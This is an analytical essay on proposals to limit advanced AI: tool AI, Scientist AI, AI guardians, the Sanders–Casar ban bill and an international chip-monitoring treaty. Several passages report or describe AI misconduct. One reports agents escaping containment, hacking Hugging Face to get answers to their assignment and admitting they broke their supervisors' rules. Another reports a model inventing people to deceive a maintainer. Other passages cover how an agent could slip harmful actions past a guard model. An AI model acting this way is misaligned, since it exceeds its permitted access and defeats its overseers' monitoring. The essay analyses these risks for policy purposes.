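Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a similar aim in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025). He proposes AI that is superhuman in particular fields, has limited autonomy and always remains subordinate to people. His best example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of the difficult diagnostic cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20% at most and ordered more expensive tests. Suleyman rejects AI that improves itself endlessly and acts with high autonomy, and thinks specialized systems would be easier to contain.

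The proposal's main weakness is that it doesn't define where a field ends. One of Suleyman's other examples is a companion to help everyone learn, work and get things done, which is hardly specialized. He also sets no measurable limit on autonomy, so Microsoft would decide whether it had kept its promise. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that the company would give up some capability to keep control. But Suleyman admits that less safe systems might develop faster, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the new team as part of Microsoft's effort to catch up with its rivals. If Microsoft is behind, it has a strong reason to relax its own limits.

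### Two powerful guardians

The powerful optimizer that Yudkowsky proposes in *Amputation of Destiny* would be a superintelligence without conscious experience, so its builders could change or delete it without wronging it if they made a mistake. *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers* summarizes a further problem, which is that an AI that simulated people in enough detail might create conscious minds trapped inside it. Its designers would therefore need a way to recognize computations that are definitely not people. With the optimizer in place, people who had grown more intelligent would eventually decide what kind of galaxy to create and who should live in it.

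The machine would still need a goal. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. For example, someone who asks for a drink from a bottle without knowing it is poisoned wouldn't want that drink if they knew. Under this proposal, the builders wouldn't have to write down the correct values in advance.

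The weakest point is that people couldn't check the AI's conclusions about what their wiser selves would want. If it decided that a better-informed humanity would give up meat, it might overrule billions of people who want to eat meat. Leaving out consciousness doesn't make a wrong goal safer, because an unconscious machine can still make its own decisions about how to pursue that goal.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought this plan would need astounding breakthroughs, and in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) he proposed a less ambitious guardian. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people can't monitor it well enough. An AI Nanny would therefore watch the whole world and control a large force of robots. It would work to end disease and scarcity, and prevent technologies that threatened its mission. Its programming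 would discourage it from changing its goals, from quickly becoming more intelligent, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which people would have had time to design.

Goertzel calls the Nanny mildly superhuman, but he imagines it as far above humans as humans are above apes, so people may be no more able to supervise it than apes are to supervise people. It would also need to be trustworthy from the start, because it would have the power to resist correction. *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making it safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replies that the Nanny is easier to build because its goals don't have to survive drastic self-improvement. That removes one problem, but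 he admits that the Nanny might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening when people point out such mistakes.

Both guardians would be superhuman agents with enormous power, so these proposals limit only what the agent in charge is like or how long it rules. Tool AI, Scientist AI and humanist superintelligence are the proposals that try to avoid putting such an agent in charge.

### One cancer drug, two ways

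Suppose a research centre wants a drug for a rare cancer. It could use AI as a tool and let people make every decision, or give the whole job to an agent with a robotic laboratory:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | The AI ranks the tumour's proteins, and researchers pick one | The AI picks one |
| Find a molecule | The AI predicts which molecules will work, and chemists choose which to make | The AI designs molecules and orders them |
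| Test it in the laboratory | Staff run each round and decide what to try next | The AI runs round after round |
| Test it in patients | Doctors and regulators approve each stage | Doctors and regulators approve each stage, using documents the AI wrote |

Suppose the laboratory work takes 50 rounds of four days each, and researchers using the tool need another three days after each round to decide what to do next. The work then takes 350 days with the tool and 200 with the agent. If the trials in patients take six years either way, the agent saves about five months, or 6% of the total time. Five researchers would spend a combined 750 working days on these decisions. At $200,000 a year each, that would cost about $650,000, which is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that trials can cost. The agent's advantage would be much greater for a company looking for a thousand drugs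 at once, which would need over 3,000 person-years of decisions.

People using the tool can stop or redirect the project after any round. If the agent runs the project, the first decision the law requires people to make might be whether to test the drug on patients. By then the agent could have ordered dangerous chemicals or left out unfavorable results, and regulators would be relying on its records.

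The centre could also compromise by having people fix the budget and the list of permitted chemicals at the start, then review the work every ten rounds. The reviews would take 15 days instead of 150, which would keep 90% of the time saved and still give people five chances to step in. Aguirre accepts that curing every disease would take longer with tools and calls this a real drawback. In this example the delay is small, because most of the time goes on trials that an agent can't speed up.

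### Would agents outcompete tools?

Other kinds of work have no six-year trial. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, removing that person doubles its speed. Gwern Branwen uses this example in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to argue that competition will push people out. He also describes chess teams that pair people with computers. The people made the teams stronger at first, but by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly causing losses.

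Branwen's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at and what to try. Patients who take a new drug may live longer only because doctors gave it to healthier people, and the surest way to find out is to assign the drug at random. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the same problem and predicts that an AI that can't experiment will always be behind one that can. This overlooks that people could run the experiments for the AI. Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor can design experiments, and developers may use the results to train the next version. This is slower than letting the AI run its own experiments, but the AI can still learn about causes.

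Branwen also points out that an agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose not to act. An agent is therefore at least as capable as a tool, but buyers also care about what can go wrong. A hospital might pay more for a system that can't email patients or change their prescriptions. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports his prediction. AI now does much longer software tasks on its own than it did in early 2025, and it is becoming more autonomous in science too. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes research from idea to finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review for a conference workshop. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that the British funding agency has begun experimenting with AI in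 science, and describes systems that propose experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan more.

Bengio, the best-known advocate of AI without agency, has also changed direction and started designing agents. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that his next step after a safety monitor was an agent based on Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that the organization is working on such an agent. Developers are evidently under pressure to build agents rather than tools.

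But people still direct much of the work, even at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have strong reasons to automate it and some of the best models for doing so. So far, AI does longer stretches of work between human decisions, which looks more like the compromise in the cancer example than an agent in sole charge.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

Even a company that sold only predictors couldn't be sure that they would stay predictors. A short program could turn one into an agent by repeating three steps:

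1. Ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Report what happened and ask again.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn a predictor into an agent, even by accident. The predictor might even recommend it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of every available resource, and that the AI is one of the most useful. For example, an honest predictor asked for the fastest way to cure cancer might answer that it should be allowed to run the laboratory.

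Bengio's main defence is to use the predictor as a guard. Before an agent took an action, such as installing a software update, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk was too high. But a clever agent could search for actions the guard misjudges. If the guard missed one harmful action in a thousand and the agent considered ten thousand harmful actions, about ten would get through. Bengio would therefore use the same model as both agent and guard, and have it reject any question if it rates its own answer as unreliable. This should make it harder for the agent to outwit the guard, but the 2026 proof doesn't extend to such agents.

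A guard also wouldn't help against an owner who removed it. Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an AI escaping control by accident. An AI with no goals of its own can still be used by a dictator, so all three proposals need rules about who may use the AI as well as what it can do.

### When advice becomes command

People can also lose authority to a tool that never acts. Microsoft's system scored 85% on the medical cases where doctors scored at most 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the AI alone would be right about 23 times as often as the doctor alone (0.85 × 0.80 compared with 0.15 × 0.20). A conscientious doctor would therefore almost always follow the AI on cases like these, and after ten years she might no longer be able to recognize the exceptions. Branwen compares this to drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking,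 and cites signs that the human overseers of American military drones were becoming rubber stamps.

The doctor would still have decisions to make. A patient with an incurable tumour may prefer three months at home to six in hospital, and a better diagnosis doesn't settle that. The hospital could also check the AI without matching its ability. Of a thousand predictions made with 90% confidence, about 900 should come true, and a clerk could count how many did. This works for tumours that shrink or grow within weeks, but not for a pension reform whose effects take 30 years to appear.

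Whether people stay in charge also depends on the form of the advice. Karnofsky's original example of tool AI was Google Maps, which scores several routes and lets the driver choose. If an AI gave a health minister three plans for the hospitals, with the likely costs, waiting times and deaths under each, she would still be governing. If it gave her only one plan, which she couldn't judge, and she knew that ministers who had rejected such plans had usually regretted it, the AI would in effect be making the decision.

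## Could a limit on AI capability be agreed and enforced?

A human-level limit and Tool AI would both depend on nobody building more powerful agents, which one careful company can't ensure. In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders, including Musk and Bengio, asked AI companies to pause for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The companies did not pause, and campaigners have since turned to laws and treaties.

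The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Aguirre directs, launched the best-known appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, in late 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as Bengio, Prince Harry, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

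The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says this is only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Whether he is right depends on how hard the first condition is to meet. If Yampolskiy is correct that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, scientists will never reach that consensus and the prohibition will last for ever. If LeCun is correct, it might end within a few years. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had agreed or how to measure public buy-in. But the second condition addresses Häggström's complaint about consent, because the public could still refuse after the scientists were satisfied.

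### What the Sanders–Casar Act would ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. They had announced it three weeks earlier, citing an incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and admitted to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

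The Act combines three restrictions:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence.
- A ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence.
- A pause in work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

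People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a court action that forces a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Raus's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the British MP Alex Sobel has proposed similar legislation with support from the campaign group ControlAI.

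The sponsors' descriptions of the first ban differ. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, Sanders and Casar say it covers AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their September 23 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a ban only on AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Stan's description of the bill itself is close to the press release. The summary's wording is stricter, because it would forbid even some AIs that a human-level limit would allow.

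Neither wording specifies which human to compare the AI with, and the answer for current models depends heavily on that:

| Wording | What it covers | Would it ban the best models of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary of the Act | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Almost certainly |
| Press release of September 23 | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains | Probably, if the comparison is with an average person; probably not, if it is with experts |
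| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Probably not yet |

Current models can write a working program, translate Portuguese and prove a theorem, none of which an average person can do. GPT-4 arguably met the one-page summary's standard in 2023. Experts are harder to beat across most domains, partly because AI still needs direction on the long projects that make up much of their work.

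The Act also counts an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Current models probably couldn't do this. METR agreed in its October review of Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But a regulator can't test for this ability directly and would have to infer it from simulations and smaller incidents.

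### The clause that would reach today's AI

The ban on precursor characteristics matters more to AI companies than any definition of superintelligence. The bill lists six of these traits, and any one of them would make a system illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". The others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

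Lawyers could argue about whether the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, or that AI doesn't "automate" research while people still steer most of it, as they do at Google DeepMind. But a prosecutor could quote the sponsors, who, as Reason points out, have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI.

The trait of deceiving humans is even broader. Mythos 5 invented several people to win over a software maintainer, so it would clearly qualify. Read literally, the clause might also cover an ordinary chatbot that can bluff in a game of Mafia. Reason makes a good case that the Act would ban the leading models now in use, even if its sponsors intended to ban only superintelligence.

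The ban also covers people who merely possess such a system. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking benchmark, and anyone can download it. The penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a student who keeps a copy on a university server might face them. Congress could fix this by exempting existing models or by setting a threshold for each trait.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, avoided the problem by combining several traits. It describes superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and could modify itself to escape human control, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. This is close to Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The definition would exclude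 a chatbot that can bluff but can't work alone for a week. However, the bill would set up a programme to assess such systems rather than ban them.

### Can a law ban what does not exist?

Raus argues that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, and that governments should therefore enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) calls today's AI a set of narrow tools that resemble enormous "if-then" trees, says that autonomous agents are decades away, and suggests that AI companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful.

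Companies may well benefit from making their AI sound dangerous, but the claim that AI is narrow and follows hand-written rules is out of date. A single model can now write software, diagnose illnesses and prove theorems, and programmers don't write if-then rules for language models. Agents already work for hours without direction, and some have broken into real computer systems. AI already outperforms all humans at some cognitive tasks, though not yet at most.

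Laws often ban things before they exist. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had stationed any. Waiting until an AI that exceeds humanity has been built would also defeat the purpose of a ban if the danger is real. Existing law can punish a company after its AI hacks a hospital, but nobody would be left to enforce the law if an AI killed everyone.

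Raus's objection is strongest on definition. A developer facing 20 years in prison needs to know in advance whether the next model will be legal, and can't tell from the phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance." A limit on training computation would be clear, although it would restrict ability less and less as algorithms improve. Lawmakers could also specify particular tests and scores, or adopt something like Pachocki's limit on perplexity. An inspector could apply any of these limits, even though they describe superintelligence less well than the Act does.

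### How a treaty could work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes in detail how governments might carry out a prohibition like the Statement's. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone using more than 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Existing models would stay in use.

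The treaty is stricter than the American bill about new models and more lenient about old ones. The bill's pause starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would forbid that, but it would let people keep using models that the bill's precursor clause might make them delete.

Governments can enforce such a treaty because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. The work would go roughly like this:

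1. Intelligence agencies and police find the existing chips. They use sales records, compulsory reports from owners, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle them to an unmonitored site.
3. Owners move large groups of chips into monitored buildings. Anything more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, counts as a large group.
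4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Where training is legal, they also check that developers use only approved methods.
5. Governments restrict research on more capable general AI, and interview the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues put their number in the thousands or tens of thousands.
6. If a country breaks the rules or refuses to join, the others can withhold chips and impose sanctions. As a last resort they could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which might include sabotage or force.

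The inspectors would need continuous physical access at first. Later, engineers could build some of the checks into the chips. One check would show roughly how far a chip is from a known server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed reply to the server's message within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. A chip could also have a licence for a fixed number of operations, after which it would need a new code from the regulator.

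Both methods still require finding the chips first. Scher and colleagues warn that remote checks are at an early stage, and that owners of existing chips could decline to install the software. An owner might also extract a chip's secret key and leave the key near the server while using the chip elsewhere, so the hardware would have to resist tampering.

Tracking chips and questioning researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might hold more power than any government has now. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but otherwise people would put up with the surveillance for little benefit.

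### What would weaken it

Sixteen H100s hidden in a warehouse and run at half their top speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slow enough to be tolerable. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in four weeks. Cheaper chips would make secret training even easier. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those, so they propose restricting research as well as hardware.

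Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A new kind of AI that needed far less computation could make the inspection system useless with little warning.

Open cheating would be faster than secret cheating, because the treaty leaves the big data centres standing. At half its top speed, OpenAI's site at Abilene could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 minutes and 10²⁷ in under 12 days. A real training run would take time to prepare and would use the chips less efficiently. Even so, a government that expelled the inspectors might finish a very large model before other countries had agreed on sanctions. Dismantling the chips and the factories would extend the time needed to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but would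 also take away much of the AI that people already use.

A treaty also can't recall the copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded, and the best of these models are only months behind the leading ones. Casar argues that American rules would slow Chinese developers too, because they train their models partly on the output of American ones. This may be true for as long as they depend on American models. That dependence gives the United States some influence over the pace of Chinese development, but none over models already released.

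The most serious weakness of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is that AI has advanced since they designed it. They wanted to stop AI before it could do much of the work of AI research. Once such a system exists, they write, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, and their design concentrates on training. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would need the more intrusive controls. Interviewing scientists would also achieve less, because a laboratory can now put ten thousand AI agents to work on one problem, and the agents won't report a violation to a journalist as a scientist might.

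### Two countries in a race

Even a treaty that inspectors could enforce needs countries that want to sign it. Suppose two countries each choose whether to stop or race. If both stop, each gets 0 points. If superintelligence turns out to be safe, the country that builds it first gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If it turns out badly, both lose 100. When both race, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs to the first country then depend on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is:

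| First country | Second country | Payoff if the risk is 2% | Payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Stops | 7.8 | −12 |
| Stops | Races | −11.8 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −2 | −20 |

At a 2% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −2, although both would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a country that expects the other to stop should stop too, because even winning isn't worth the danger. But if it expects the other to race, it should race, because it faces the danger anyway and might as well try to win. Both stopping and both racing are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on whether the countries trust each other to stop.

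In this model, a country that puts the risk at *p* should stop if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is greater than:

(1 − p) / (10p)

If the risk of extinction is 20%, a country has reason to cooperate when it sees at least a 40% chance that its rival will too. At 10%, it needs to be 90% sure, and below about 9%, no amount of trust is enough. These thresholds come from invented point values that make extinction ten times worse than losing the race. A government that considered extinction a hundred times worse would have reason to cooperate at a risk of only 1%.

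Some leaders of AI companies talk as though they are in the game of trust. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and in February Amodei said much the same about slowing down. Such statements commit them to nothing while nobody else has stopped, but they suggest that a believable promise from the others could change what these companies do.

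Inspection can make stopping attractive even to a country that isn't worried. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat in time to stop the project, and a country that is caught loses 5 points. A country that puts the risk at 2% would lose by cheating if the chance of being caught were above 61%. For a country that saw no risk, the figure would be 67%. Inspection can therefore work without catching every cheat, but it has to be quick. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If inspectors took longer than that to notice a secret project, an honest country might be too far behind to respond.

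Inspection does less to persuade a country that expects to win the race. If it has an 80% chance of coming first and puts the risk at 2%, it can expect 3.9 points from an open race and zero if both countries stop. It would prefer the treaty only if it thought the risk was above about 6%. A country that is ahead and unworried can therefore keep both countries racing, however worried the other is.

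### Why nobody has cloned a person

When scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, human cloning seemed inevitable to many people. Dozens of countries have since banned creating cloned babies, and no such birth has been confirmed, even though researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018 and the United States has no federal law against cloning people.

The restraint held mainly because hardly anyone had much to gain. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds of miscarriage or deformity when they could use ordinary fertility treatment. A country would not lose a war or a market because its rivals cloned people. In the game above, the prize would be close to zero, so neither side would race even without inspectors. Lawmakers could also draw a clear line. Several countries let scientists clone human embryos for research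 but forbid them to implant one in a womb, and everyone can tell whether that has happened.

A limit on superintelligence would be hard to agree on and enforce. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of building it, governments think it could decide wars, and no single visible step separates a permitted model from a forbidden one. The nearest equivalent to such a step is a threshold for training computation, which researchers keep making easier to avoid.

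Sanders prefers the example of the arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). In their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles that both valued. They destroyed almost 2,700 of them and let each other's inspectors watch. This is a better precedent than cloning, because the two governments distrusted each other and had a military reason to cheat. But missiles are easy to count, can't be copied like software, and earned no money for anyone who kept them. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

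### Trump, Xi and the voters

"We will only encourage superintelligence," Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, as Common Dreams reports. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was far ahead of China. He was probably promising to encourage AI in general, because he said in the same speech that he had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as "artificial" made it sound fake. He was clearer about international limits, rejecting any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

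China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. These steps don't limit what either country may build, but they resemble the first stage of the plan that Scher and colleagues propose, in which governments exchange information and build confidence before adding restrictions.

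Casar thinks the United States should not wait for China. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he argues that American rules would show other countries that the United States was serious about a deal and, together with export controls, would slow dangerous AI elsewhere. Raus replies that China would not obey such rules and that a ban would leave Americans worse defended against cyberattacks. The six-month estimate supports Raus's argument if the United States pauses and nothing else changes. It supports Casar's only if the pause leads to a treaty within six months, which would be very fast.

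Some people who worry about AI oppose the Act. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause of even several years may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent ban adopted by one country alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Congress could answer the complaint about permanence by adding the Statement's conditions to the bill, which would take one sentence. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, have publicly supported the Act.

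Polls seem to show strong public support for a limit, though the organizations that publish them favour restrictions. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe and that people can control it, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because a person can want both regulation and a race, or have no opinion.

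Casar cites a later poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% supported "an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence" and about 25% opposed it. The quoted wording is Casar's and may not match the poll's question. An immediate ban also differs from a prohibition that ends when scientists agree. Neither result shows whether people would still support a ban if it took away the chatbot they use at work, as the precursor clause might.

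The Act has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, and he hoped some Republicans would vote for it. Recursive self-improvement would be a narrower target than superintelligence, and more urgent because the research is happening now. It would also be harder to inspect than a training run, because a company that uses AI to improve its products and one that uses AI to build that AI's successor may be running the same agents on the same chips in the same building.
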